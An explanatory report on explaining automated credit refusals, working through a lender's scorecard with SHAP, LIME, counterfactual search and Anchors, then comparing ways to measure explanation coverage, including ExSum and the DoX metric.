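|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 632 | −8 | 1/3 |
| Missed payments | 610 | 602 | −8 | 1/6 |
| Years at address | 610 | 602 | −8 | 1/6 |
| Both | 580 | 572 | −8 | 1/3 |

The change is the same every time because the scorecard has no interactions, so income's share is −8. The same calculation gives −30 each for missed payments and years at address, which matches the reason codes. The three shares add up to −68, the difference between the decorator's score and the average applicant's. Shapley values add up this way for any model.

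The averaging makes a difference if the lender explains the decision instead of the score. v(S) is then 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The lender would approve the average applicant, even if she had any one of the decorator's values. It would also approve her with the decorator's income and either of the other two values, since both combinations score 602. Her score falls below 600 only if she has both the missed payment and the short time at the address. Adding the decorator's income never changes the result, whatever the order, so income's share is zero and the other two features get −1/2 each. The lender could therefore truthfully report that income accounted for none of the refusal.

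The number of combinations grows from eight with three features to more than a million with 20, so SHAP software usually samples the combinations or uses shortcuts that work for particular types of model. It also has to fill in values for the features it has not yet replaced, commonly from a set of past applicants, so whoever sets it up is again choosing a comparison group.

### LIME

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It approximates a complicated model with a simple formula that only has to be accurate for applicants similar to the decorator.

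The software first creates many variants of her application, for instance with a slightly higher income or a more recent move, and runs each through the lender's model. Variants that resemble her real application receive more weight. The software then finds the simple formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Here z is a variant, f(z) is the model's output for it, and π(z) is its weight. The squared term measures how far the simple formula's output is from the model's. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which keeps the number of features in the explanation low.

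If LIME explains the decorator's score and the penalty is negligible, it recovers the scorecard's 4 points per thousand euros, −60 per missed payment and 10 per year. These slopes show how fast the score changes with each feature, not how much each feature contributed to it. They also depend on the units, so income's slope would be 0.004 if the lender measured income in euros. To turn slopes into reasons, the lender must multiply them by some difference, such as the decorator's distance from the average applicant, which again gives −8, −30 and −30. LIME software often avoids the units problem by sorting values into ranges, so a reason might read "fewer than three years at address".

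Somebody has to choose the size of the neighbourhood. If the variants change the decorator's income by at most EUR 2,000 and her time at the address by at most a year, and leave the missed payment unchanged, none of them scores above 590. The lender would refuse every one, so a LIME explanation of the decision would give each feature a slope of zero. A wider neighbourhood would include some approvals and produce reasons, but those reasons would describe people less like her. Because the variants are random, two runs can also give different results.

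### Counterfactual search

In 2017, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation. The following year, they and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations. Fresz and colleagues describe the aim as giving people advice they could act on without revealing how the model works.

The software looks for an invented applicant x′ who gets the desired result and differs as little as possible from the real applicant x. It minimises

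λ × [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the target, here 600 points, and d is the distance between the two applicants. λ determines how much it matters to reach the target. If λ is too low, the search stops early. With λ at 0.01 and the distances below, for example, the best solution is an income of about EUR 34,700, which scores 598.75, and the lender would still refuse. The software therefore raises λ until the result is close enough to the target, and should then check that the lender would approve.

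To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, and add up the results. Suppose the typical variation is EUR 10,000 for income, half a missed payment, and three years at an address. Each of three changes would get the decorator approved on its own:

- an income EUR 7,000 higher, at a distance of 7/10 = 0.7;
- three more years at her address, at a distance of 3/3 = 1;
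- no missed payment, at a distance of 1/0.5 = 2.

The search picks income, so the lender can tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned EUR 35,000. But this result also depends on a choice. If incomes among the lender's applicants typically varied by only EUR 5,000, the same raise would be a distance of 1.4, and the search would pick the address instead.

The decorator cannot undo a missed payment, so a lender that wants to offer her recourse should exclude that feature from the search. Changing one feature can also change another. If she moved to another city for a job that paid EUR 35,000, her years at the address would fall to zero, her score would be 580 and the lender would refuse her again. Some programs therefore offer several counterfactuals to choose from, including some that combine changes to different features. The decorator would get the loan if she earned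 EUR 2,000 more and stayed at her address for two more years.

*A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (Hsieh, Bi and colleagues, 2024) lists ten kinds of counterfactual method. One searches for the most similar real person who received the other result, so the example can't be an impossible applicant, but it might reveal something about a past customer.

### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin also developed Anchors, published in 2018, which produces rules. An anchor is a set of conditions that is enough to fix the result, almost regardless of the other features. For a rule A, the software estimates the precision

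P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A )

which is the share of variants meeting the conditions that get the same result as the decorator. The user sets a minimum, such as 95%.

The search begins with an empty rule and adds conditions one by one. Suppose the lender would refuse 55% of variants with at least one missed payment, which is too few. Adding "at most two years at the address" raises this to 80%, because applicants who meet both conditions need a good income to pass. Adding "income below EUR 35,000" raises the precision to 100%, because nobody who meets all three conditions can reach 600 points. The software uses most of its queries to test promising conditions, and among the rules that are precise enough it selects the one that applies to the most people.

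The decorator would learn from the anchor that the lender refuses people who earn less than EUR 35,000, have missed a payment and have lived at their address for two years or less. These conditions are sufficient for a refusal, but the lender can also refuse people who do not meet all of them. After three years at her address, the rule would no longer apply to the decorator, but she would have 582 points and the lender would still refuse her. She might therefore wrongly conclude from the anchor that she only has to wait another year.

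### One refusal with several main reasons

All of these results are correct for the scorecard, but they differ on what a lender would call the main reason.

| Method | Main reason for the decorator |
|---|---|
| Reason codes or SHAP on the score, compared with the average applicant | Missed payment and years at address (30 points each) |
| Reason codes, compared with applicants who barely passed | Income (20 points) |
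| SHAP on the decision, compared with the average applicant | Missed payment and years at address (half each, income zero) |
| Counterfactual search | Income (EUR 7,000 more) |
| Anchors | All three features together |

The clearest conflict is between SHAP and the counterfactual. SHAP explains why the decorator has 68 points fewer than the average applicant, while the counterfactual shows how she could have gained the 28 points she needed. Her income is close to the average, so it explains little of the 68-point gap. A higher income would still close the 28-point gap, because the counterfactual can raise her income above the average, as it does with EUR 35,000.

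Fresz and colleagues make a common recommendation to use more than one method, since agreement between methods can indicate that the explanations are correct. They note that there is no established way to resolve disagreements. The scorecard shows that two methods can disagree without either being wrong, so the lender should first check whether they compared the applicant with the same people and explained the same output.

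The choice also affects the decorator. If the missed payment is her bank's mistake, she needs to know that it lowered her score, which would otherwise have been 632. If all her data are correct, the figure for income is more useful. A lender that gives her only one of these reasons may leave out the one she could have used, even if the reason it gives is true.

### What a language model can offer

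A controller may use a large language model to read text that a decision depends on, such as a cover letter or an applicant's account of a missed payment. The controller can then ask the model to write reasons for its own output. Hsieh and colleagues include this "direct querying" among the techniques for interpreting language models.

The reasons can come before or after the result. If the controller asks for them afterwards, the language model generates them like any other text, by producing likely words from the input and what it has already written. This process does not look up what caused the result. For example, a model that received the decorator's application and her refusal might write that she had a "limited credit history", which is a common reason for refusing people but not one the scorecard uses. Anyone with the scorecard would notice the error, but there would be no scorecard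 to check if the language model had made the decision itself.

If the model writes its reasons before the result, they can affect the result because the model generates it from text that includes them. The result may still depend on something the reasons leave out, such as the postcode on the decorator's letter. A tester can check for this by changing the postcode and running the model again, as with any other kind of model.

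A language model can also list the sources it drew on. In a common design, separate software searches a set of documents, such as the lender's policies and the applicant's file, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. The software can log these passages. This log could be more useful to the decorator than the stated reasons, because it would show whether the search had retrieved a bank statement belonging to someone else with the same name. But the log only shows what the model received, some of which it may have ignored, and does not include what the model learned in training. If the model writes the citations itself, they are generated text too, so someone has to check that the passages exist and support the reasons.

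### Choosing a method

Controllers can choose from many explanation methods, but there is little agreement on what the methods should achieve. *Position* (2026) used a language model to analyse 617 papers on explainable AI and found that 77% proposed new methods, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to accomplish.

Fresz and colleagues list 17 qualities an explanation might need. They take 12 from earlier research, such as correctness, size and relevance to the user, and add five about the process, including whether people can object and whether the controller can save the explanation for later. They conclude that different areas of law require different qualities and that current methods do not fully satisfy any of them. Correctness is a particular problem because neither LIME nor SHAP guarantees it.

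In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) score explanation methods on each group of provisions in the AI Act. They collected 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept the ten methods cited in at least ten surveys. These include SHAP, LIME, Anchors and DiCE, a program that searches for several different counterfactuals at once. They excluded models that people can read directly, so a lender cannot use the results to compare using SHAP with switching to a scorecard.

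The researchers rated each method from 1 (property not exhibited) to 5 (fully exhibited) on seven properties in three categories:

- Faithfulness: the explanation includes no irrelevant features, omits no relevant ones, and covers the model's full rationale.
- Robustness: it stays similar if the input changes slightly, and it is hard to manipulate.
- Complexity: it uses few features, and it has enough detail.

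Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for initial ratings of the explanation methods, then revised every rating against the published research. The ratings are therefore expert judgements about the literature, not measurements from a new experiment. The researchers say that a method's rating is meaningful only in comparison with the ratings of the other methods on the list.

One of the researchers, a legal expert, then determined which properties the law requires. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. For Article 86, which gives an affected person the right to an explanation, the mandatory properties are stability, a small number of features and the first two properties under faithfulness. Resistance to manipulation is partly required. The researchers do not read Article 86 as requiring the explanation to cover the model's full rationale,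 although they do read the rules on technical documentation that way.

The calculation divides each rating by 5, takes the weighted average within each category, and then averages the three categories. A method scores zero if it cannot do the type of explanation that the provision calls for. SHAP has ratings of 5 and 5 for the two faithfulness properties, 4 and 4 for robustness, and 3 for the number of features. Its score for Article 86 is

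[ (1 + 1) / 2 + (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 + 0.6 ] / 3 = (1 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80

The same calculation gives these results for the methods described above:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Article 86 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

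Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores "should not be interpreted as proof of legal compliance" and depend on careful implementation. They recommend using the scores to choose promising methods. This limit is sensible, but it fits poorly with their statement elsewhere that a score can be read as a percentage of regulatory alignment. The lowest rating is 1, so a method with none of the required properties would still score 0.20.

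They also shifted the legal weights by up to 0.2 to test whether the ranking depends on them, and the order of the methods stayed the same. They did not vary the ratings in this test, although the ratings are less certain than the weights. If Anchors were rated 4 instead of 5 for using few features, its score for Article 86 would fall to 0.61 and it would drop from second place to fifth.

The scores are also a poor guide to any particular letter. DiCE has the lowest possible rating for stability because its search can return different results on different runs, but a lender using a scorecard with three features can find the nearest counterfactual exactly. If the lender compared the decorator with the wrong group, SHAP's explanation would not help her, despite its perfect score for faithfulness.

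Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber systematically reviewed research that tries to link law and explainable AI, and found that most of it does not succeed, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Sovrano and colleagues' framework at least makes its legal reading explicit, so a lawyer who disagrees can change a weight and recalculate. Sovrano and colleagues plan to test it on systems in use, where lawyers and engineers would judge whether the scores follow the legal requirements.

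### From the output to the letter

Once the lender has chosen a method, it has to decide how many reasons to give. With two reasons from SHAP, the decorator's letter would account for 60 of the 68 points, but it would leave out income, which might be the easiest for her to improve. The reasons also depend on how the lender defines its features. If it had split stability into years at the address and years with the same bank, and she had lost 15 points on each, both would rank below the missed payment. A letter with only one reason would then leave out stability, even though she lost as many points on it in total as on the missed payment.

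For the wording, the ICO recommends translating a system's variables into everyday language and clarifying how a statistical result applies to the person concerned. "Years at address: −30" could become "You have lived at your current address for two years, and our average applicant has lived at theirs for five." This gives the decorator a fact to check and the direction of its effect. A lender could use a language model to draft such sentences, but it would have to make sure the draft added no reasons to those in the method's output.

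Fresz and colleagues point out that most explanation methods are not causal. SHAP can show that the scorecard took points off for a recent move, but not that moving makes people less likely to repay. The letter should therefore use words like "because" carefully, attributing the lost points to the lender's scoring system without suggesting that the decorator is unreliable.

A short letter could combine the results of two methods:

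*Your application scored 572 points, and we approve applications with 600 or more. Compared with our average applicant, you lost most points because our records show one missed payment and because you have lived at your address for two years. If the missed payment is an error, please tell us, as you would have scored 632 without it. If your other details had been the same, we would also have approved an income of EUR 35,000.*

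The layout determines what she notices first. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a systematic review of how systems present explanations, notes that developers often treat presentation as secondary and that the resulting systems are not useful to their users. The lender could put the sentence about the possible error at the top of this letter, since she might have limited time to contest the decision. It could put a chart of SHAP values in an appendix for an adviser.

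The letter is also missing several things that no explanation method produces. The ICO's six types of explanation show how much has to come from elsewhere:

| ICO type | What the decorator could receive | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Her score, the pass mark and the main reasons | The scorecard or an explanation method |
| Data | The income, payment record and address history that the lender used, and who supplied them | The lender's records |
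| Responsibility | Whom to contact for a human review, how long it takes and what the reviewer will consider | The lender's procedures |
| Fairness | Whether the lender treated similar applicants the same way | Tests for bias, and counterfactuals |
| Safety and performance | How accurate the scoring system is and how uncertain its results are | Validation tests |
| Impact | What the refusal means for her and what might change it | The lender's policies, and counterfactuals |

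According to the ICO, a controller may not have to give every person all six types of explanation, and the right combination depends on the decision and the audience. The explanation of impact is often more useful before a decision, when the person can still choose whether to take part.

For fairness, the ICO suggests using counterfactuals to show whether a similar person of a different ethnicity or gender would have received the same result. The decorator's scorecard would always pass this test because it contains neither feature. It could still disadvantage a group whose members move house more often. The ICO separately tells developers to watch for such hidden proxies, and the lender would have to compare results across many applicants to find one.

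## Ways to define and calculate explanation coverage

To report on its explanations as a whole, a lender can count letters, legal requirements, people or questions. Suppose the decorator's second lender, the one with the scorecard, received 10,000 applications last year and refused 3,000. It could calculate five kinds of coverage, each a fraction.

| Kind | Numerator | Denominator | The lender's figure | Main use |
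|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Explanations sent | Decisions that require one | 2,940 of 3,000 (98%) | Finding people who received nothing |
| Disclosure | Required items that the letter contains | Required items that apply | 6 of 8 (75%) | Checking a letter against the law |
| Input, for one rule | Applications that meet the rule's conditions | All applications | 1,200 of 10,000 (12%) | Seeing how widely a reason applies |
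| Recourse | Refused people for whom a search finds an achievable change | All refused people | 2,400 of 3,000 (80%) | Seeing how many people could get a different result |
| Question | Relevant questions that the information answers | All relevant questions | 12 of 20 (60%) | Finding gaps in what a letter tells people |

The average of these percentages is 65%, but it has no meaning because the fractions count different things. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explainable AI. They note that some researchers merge several measures into one score, and that there is no agreement on how to do this.

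### Letters sent

The lender's delivery coverage of 98% means that 60 people never learned why it had refused them. The lender controls the denominator, because it decides which decisions to treat as automated. If it classed those 60 refusals as human decisions, it could report 2,940 letters out of 2,940, or 100%. UK controllers must inform people after every automated decision. If this duty is read more strictly to include approvals, the denominator rises to 10,000 and coverage falls to 29.4%, unless approved applicants also received some information.

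A letter counts as sent even if it is blank or goes to an old address. Old addresses are a particular concern for this lender because its scorecard deducts points for a recent move.

Still, delivery coverage is the only one of the five that shows when a person got nothing, and better wording cannot help someone who received no letter. It is also easy to calculate and act on, because the lender can look up the 60 names and write to them.

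### Items that the law requires

To calculate disclosure coverage, someone first has to list what the law requires the explanation to include. Suppose a lawyer decides that the refusal letter needs eight items: that software made the decision, the categories of data it used, the applicant's own data, where those data came from, how the scorecard used them, what the refusal means for her, how to contest it, and how to get a human review. If the letter leaves out where the data came from and how to get a human review, it includes six of the eight items, so its coverage is 75%.

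Another lawyer might treat contesting the decision and getting a human review as a single item. The letter would then score 6 out of 7 (86%) if partial information is enough for that item, and 5 out of 7 (71%) if it is not. The required items are also hard to count for notices. Article 13 of the GDPR has 12 lettered points, but several combine more than one item, and others apply only in some cases, such as when the controller sends data outside the EU.

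The calculation also gives every item the same weight. A letter that left out only how the scorecard used the data would score 7 out of 8, higher than the lender's real letter, but the applicant would not know why she was refused. A lender can also raise its score by mentioning an item while saying little about it, as D&B did when it told CK that her data had received "equal weighting".

Supporters of checklists can reply that anyone can repeat the check, and that the lender's intentions don't affect whether an item is missing. But checking by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it for privacy notices. Orlando Amaral, Sallam Abualhaija and colleagues describe a program they built for this in *AI-enabled Automation for Completeness Checking of Privacy Policies* (2021). It identifies the kind of information in each passage of a notice and compares the result with criteria drawn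 from the GDPR.

The researchers collected 234 notices from the investment fund industry and kept 48 of them for the final test. The program found 300 of the 334 violations of the criteria in these 48 notices (89.8%) and raised 23 false alarms, so 92.9% of its warnings were correct. A regulator could use such a program to decide which notices to read first. A company should be more careful about treating a clean result as proof of compliance, because the program missed about one violation in ten. The figures also come from a single industry and predate current language models, so they are a poor guide to how well a newer program would do on a lender's notice. Even a perfect program could not tell whether a notice is true, and neither could a lawyer with a checklist.

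### Inputs that a method can explain

Engineers usually mean something else by coverage. Dembinsky and colleagues define it as the requirement that a method provide an explanation for everything that needs explaining. They sort the measures in their review into 41 groups, and only two of these concern coverage. By comparison, 18 address fidelity directly. One of the two is input coverage:

input coverage = inputs for which the method gives a valid result / all inputs tested

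The criteria for a valid explanation depend on the method. LIME needs enough variants of the input on both sides of the decision to fit its simple formula. A set of rules covers an input if at least one rule applies to it. Methods that explain a model through typical examples cover an input if at least one example is within a distance that the tester sets in advance.

SHAP can divide up the score of any application, so the lender's input coverage with SHAP is 100%. Coverage with LIME could be lower, since the software produced no valid explanation for the decorator's refusal when it tried only small changes to her application.

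The other measure, output coverage, is the share of possible results that appear in the explanation. A set of rules that describes only refusals would have an output coverage of 50%, because the lender can either refuse or approve an applicant.

Dembinsky and colleagues call coverage "trivially satisfied" if explanations exist, and rank it as a bonus that matters less than fidelity. Coverage is indeed easy to achieve, since a program that printed "insufficient credit experience" for every application would cover all 10,000. But it can be necessary for a controller, even if it is only a bonus for a researcher comparing methods. If the lender's method fails for 200 refused applicants, those 200 still have a right to an explanation, and the lender needs to know who they are. The review allows for this by saying that the ranking can change with the use.

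### Rules and the people they apply to

For a single rule, input coverage is the share of cases that meet the rule's conditions. Anchors reports it together with precision:

coverage = applications that meet the conditions / all applications

precision = applications that meet the conditions and get the predicted result / applications that meet the conditions

Suppose the lender tests the rule "at least one missed payment and at most two years at the address" on last year's 10,000 applications. The conditions apply to 1,200 of them, so the rule's coverage is 12%. The lender refused 1,080 of those 1,200, so its precision is 90%. The other 120 applicants earned enough to be approved.

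When the Anchors software tested the same two conditions on artificial variants of the decorator's application, the lender would have refused only 80% of them. Both figures are correct. Real applicants with missed payments might earn less than the artificial ones, so the lender would refuse more of them. Coverage also depends on who is counted. The 1,080 refusals that the rule predicts are 36% of all refusals, so a lender could truthfully report coverage of either 12% or 36%.

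Coverage needs to be reported with precision, because the lender can reach 100% coverage by removing all the conditions from a rule. "We refuse everyone" and "We approve everyone" both apply to all 10,000 applications. The first is right for 30% of them and the second for 70%, but neither gives anybody a reason.

Some researchers avoid the trade-off by accepting only rules that are always right. On the scorecard, the lender refuses everyone who earns EUR 28,000, has missed one payment and has lived at their address for two years. This rule is always right, but it applies only to people who match the decorator exactly. In *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026) widen the exact values in such rules into ranges, using a mathematical solver to guarantee that the result stays the same.

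The final rule depends on which range is widened first. If the lender starts with income, the rule can extend to everyone who earns less than EUR 35,000, but the limit on time at the address must stay at two years. If the lender starts with time at the address, the rule can extend to anyone who has lived there for less than 4.8 years, but income must stay at EUR 28,000 or below. Rocha Filho and colleagues' first method widens each range as far as possible before starting on the next, which can leave little room to widen the later ones. Their second method limits how far the early ranges can widen. In tests on 12 datasets, it covered up to 72.60% more cases than the first but took 55.65% longer.

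Researchers have measured coverage on both the original data and artificial cases, because a real dataset may contain too few cases to show how general a rule is. Some artificial cases could not exist, so Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, exclude impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man, before they determine which cases a rule covers. They then use coverage to discard redundant rules. If a system accepts all women, "she is pregnant" and "she is a woman" are both sufficient reasons for accepting a pregnant woman, but the second covers more people, so the first is redundant.

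This comparison also depends on the set of cases. If everyone in the sample were pregnant, the two rules would cover the same people, so neither would look more general. Cooper and Amgoud show that working from a sample makes explanations much easier to find, but no longer guarantees that the explanations for different cases are consistent with each other.

### Coverage, validity and sharpness

A rule can also describe the explanations themselves. After seeing several SHAP results, for example, an analyst might conclude that missed payments always cost an applicant many points. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, developed a way to test such conclusions. An ExSum rule has two parts, a condition that selects some features of some inputs, and a range in which the rule predicts their attributions will fall. Three measures describe its quality:

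coverage = P(the rule applies to u)

validity = P(the attribution of u is in the predicted range, given that the rule applies)

sharpness = 1 − P(a randomly chosen attribution is in the predicted range)

Here u is one feature of one input, such as one word in one sentence. The lender's 10,000 applications with three features each would give 30,000 such units. The formula for sharpness is slightly simplified. The full version averages over cases if the range varies between them, and it also avoids penalising a rule just because the correct value is common.

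Zhou and colleagues' main example is a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the word "memorable" had a high SHAP value of 0.48. A reader might infer that all words at least as positive as "memorable" have values between 0.48 and 1. Zhou and colleagues turned this inference into a rule and tested it.

| Predicted range | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
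| 0.48 to 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 1.6% | 90.4% | 28.6% |

The first rule is precise but almost always wrong, while the second is usually right, mainly because its range is so wide. A sharpness of 28.6% means that 71.4% of all words in the reviews, positive or not, have values in that range. The reader's inference from one example was therefore badly wrong, even though that example's SHAP value may have been correct.

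An analyst can raise total coverage to 100% by adding a catch-all rule that applies to everything the other rules leave out. If the catch-all predicts that an attribution can have any value, its validity is also 100%, but its sharpness is roughly zero because every possible result would fit. The equivalent in a lender's letter would be "Each of your details may have raised your score, lowered it or left it unchanged," which is true of every applicant and tells them almost nothing.

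Zhou and colleagues nevertheless recommend a catch-all rule, since it forces the analyst to account for the features that no other rule describes. They argue that nobody should read coverage alone, and that the sharpness figure shows when a rule is empty. This works well as long as the analyst publishes all three figures. They also recommend writing the rules on one part of the data and measuring them on another, so that the analyst cannot fit the rules to the test cases.

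### Refused people who could get a different result

Recourse coverage is the share of refused applicants for whom a counterfactual search finds a change that would lead to approval and that the person could make. Suppose the lender counts a change as achievable if it raises income by no more than 25%, adds no more than three years at the same address, and removes no missed payments. The decorator qualifies, because either EUR 7,000 more income or three more years at the same address would be enough for approval. Another 2,399 refused applicants also qualify, which gives a recourse coverage of 80%.

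The lender sets these limits, and they determine the result. Its scorecard adds 10 points for every year at an address, so without a limit on time, everyone would be approved eventually and recourse coverage would be 100%. Someone with 450 points would count as a success because she could wait 15 years. The measure also counts the other 600 people as failures because the lender finds no realistic change for them. Telling them so would help them more than giving them advice they can't follow, but only the advice would raise the coverage figure.

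The review by Dembinsky and colleagues includes a related measure, actionability, which is the share of counterfactuals that meet all the limits. Typical limits rule out changes to age or sex and set boundaries for other features. The denominator for actionability is the number of counterfactuals produced, while the denominator for recourse coverage is the number of people refused. If the lender's software produced counterfactuals for only 2,500 of the 3,000 refused people, and 2,400 of these met the limits, actionability would be 96% while recourse coverage stayed at 80%. Actionability describes the quality of the software's output and leaves out the 500 people for whom it produced nothing.

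Developers can answer the objection about limits by fixing and publishing them before the search, which prevents the lender from adjusting them afterwards. However, many programs build the limits into the search, so checking the results against the same limits is circular. Dembinsky and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being reliable once people optimise for it. It would be better to use limits from someone else, such as a debt adviser, or to find out a year later how many people had made the change.

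Even a good change is useless to someone who never hears about it. Suppose each letter includes the change that the search found, if there is one. The lender can't multiply 98% by 80% to find how many people received one, because the missing letters may not be spread evenly. It can only calculate limits:

minimum = 2,940 + 2,400 − 3,000 = 2,340 people (78%)

maximum = the smaller of 2,940 and 2,400 = 2,400 people (80%)

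The minimum applies if all 60 people without a letter had an achievable change, and the maximum if none of them did. The lender could get an exact number by matching the two lists, which takes little effort because both contain the same applicants.

### Questions that the information answers

A letter can contain every required item and still leave out what an applicant wants to know. Suppose the lender collects 20 questions that refused applicants have asked its call centre, and the letter answers 12 of them. The letter's question coverage is then 60%.

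The result depends heavily on who writes the questions. If the lender drops five of the unanswered ones as irrelevant, coverage rises to 12 out of 15, or 80%, without any change to the letter. The lender could also keep all 20 questions and reach 100% by attaching a long appendix that answers everything. *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining* compares this kind of explanation to recordings from a surveillance camera outside a bank, which may contain the three seconds an investigator needs among hundreds of hours of video. The paper argues that a system usually can't know in advance which part a particular person will need.

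The idea of judging explanations by the questions they answer comes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's 1983 theory. According to *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021), this theory defines an explanation as an answer with real content to one or more questions, which need not be about causes. Achinstein also required that the explainer intend to make somebody understand. If a friend asks "How are you doing?", "I am good" answers the question but would not normally count as an explanation. "I am happy because a journal has accepted my paper" would, since it also answers why.

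Software cannot easily detect an intention, so in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, Francesco Sovrano and Fabio Vitali instead count how many of a standard set of questions a text answers about its subject. They assume that a text that answers more of these questions is more explanatory, and call their measure the degree of explainability, or DoX.

The standard questions come from linguistics. The eight basic ones are what, who, how, where, when, which, whose and why. Another 17 are more specific, such as "what is the reason", "in what case", "instead of what" and "except when", and come from research on how the parts of a text relate to each other. This list is a considerable addition to the theory because Achinstein deliberately offered none, as *From Philosophy to Interfaces* points out.

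### How the degree of explainability works

To apply DoX to the decorator's letter, the lender would first list the aspects that the letter should explain, for instance "missed payment", "address" and "score". The program then works in four steps:

1. It splits the text into small units of information, roughly one clause each, and records which aspects each unit is about.
2. It combines every aspect with every standard question, which produces questions such as "Why missed payment?"
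3. A language model turns the questions and the units into lists of numbers. The more closely the numbers for a unit match those for a question, the more pertinent the program considers the unit as an answer. It ignores matches below a threshold of 0.15 and removes units that repeat the same answer.
4. It adds up the pertinence of the remaining units and calculates averages.

For a standard question q, the score is

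R(q) = (1 / |A|) × Σₐ P(a, q)

where A is the set of aspects, |A| is their number, and P(a, q) is the total pertinence of all units that answer question q about aspect a. The average DoX is the mean of R(q) over all the standard questions.

Sovrano and Vitali test the calculation on a medical example with six aspects, including "heart" and "angina". A sentence that attributes angina to a lack of oxygen in part of the heart has an average DoX of 0.29, with 0.57 for "why" and zero for "who". A sentence about a journal accepting a paper scores zero for everything because it mentions none of the aspects.

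P(a, q) is a sum with no upper limit, so DoX is not a percentage. Each new sentence about missed payments can raise the score if it is relevant and not a repetition. A lender therefore can't tell from a score of 1.5 alone whether an explanation is good or bad, and can only compare texts meant to explain the same aspects.

DoX also does not measure whether the text is true. If the lender's letter gave "limited credit history" as a reason for refusal, even though the scorecard does not consider it, DoX could be just as high. Sovrano and Vitali accept this because they regard explainability and truth as separate properties. In their view, a false explanation can still be good in other respects, as the history of science shows. DoX can therefore never be the only test of an explanation given to a refused applicant.

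### Tests with two systems and 192 people

Sovrano and Vitali tested DoX on a credit approval system and a heart disease predictor. Each system had a web page that showed its result and the output of an explanation method. They first compared these pages with versions that left out the explanation. Their second comparison used two earlier user studies in which some people could also consult a large collection of web pages on the subject. The scores below come from one of the two language models they tried.

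| Comparison | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Credit page without and with its explanation | 0.46 | 1.52 |
| Heart disease page without and with its explanation | 0.53 | 1.49 |
| Credit page alone and with 58 web pages | 1.19 | 18.75 |
| Heart disease page alone and with 103 web pages | 0.21 | 21.59 |

The scores rose each time, as they should. But the same heart disease page, with its explanation, appears twice in the table, scoring 1.49 in one comparison and 0.21 in another. Sovrano and Vitali had replaced the list of aspects with one based on the quiz in the user study, so the choice of aspects alone changed the score about sevenfold.

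The scores for individual questions are also odd. The credit page scored 1.53 on "why" and 1.46 on "where", though it should do much better on "why" because it lists the factors that an applicant should change. With the other language model, "why" came seventh of the eight basic questions, behind "where". This suggests that the program partly measures whether a text is on the right topic, not only whether it answers the question.

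In the credit study, 103 people took a quiz with seven questions. The page alone contained the answers to two of them, a question coverage of 29%, while the page and the additional material together contained all seven answers. The 52 people with the additional material did significantly better on the other five questions than the 51 people without it (p = .007). In the heart disease study, 89 students each used one of four versions and were asked 18 questions. The page alone contained the answers to three of them, and all three groups with additional material again did better on the rest.

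Sovrano and Vitali's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that DoX can replace expensive user studies. They compared participants only on questions whose answers were available to some of them and not to others. Any measure that increases with the amount of relevant text would have passed this test. By their estimate, the page alone contained about a hundredth of the information in the other versions, so counting pages would have predicted the same result.

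The studies also show how a controller could raise its score without explaining its decisions any better. The five additional questions in the credit quiz covered topics like the difference between hard and soft credit inquiries, and none was about why the bank had refused this applicant. A lender could multiply its DoX by attaching 58 web pages about credit to every letter, without adding any facts about the person. Sovrano and Vitali would reply that general facts can be necessary, because someone who learns that she has too many credit inquiries can't do much about it until she knows which kind counts. This justifies including a few such facts, but adding more keeps raising the score even after the reader has enough.

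### Using the score to check compliance

Despite these problems, an automatic score still has some appeal for regulators. In 2021, Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues examined the proposed AI Act in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* and derived four conditions for a legally useful measure. The measure should help people assess risks to their rights, work with any kind of model, adapt to the goals of different users, and be open enough for others to understand it and reproduce the results.

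DoX does well on the second condition, because it needs only text. It partly meets the fourth, since the code is public and the same input always gives the same score, but using another language model changes the numbers, for example from 18.75 to 12.86 for the credit page with its web pages. DoX adapts less well to goals, because the average gives "whose" the same weight as "why", although research that Sovrano and Vitali cite suggests that people care most about "why". Sovrano and Vitali call the equal weights naive but keep them, because any other choice would be subjective.

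To check a letter against the law, an auditor would take the list of aspects from the legal requirements. Sovrano and Vitali use a list by Bibal and colleagues, who concluded that an explanation of an automated decision should cover the main features behind it, all the features the system processed, the decision itself, and the logic of the model. For the main features, the aspects could be the names of the features that SHAP ranks highest. *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation* (2023) similarly applies DoX to what online platforms in the EU publish about how they rank search results.

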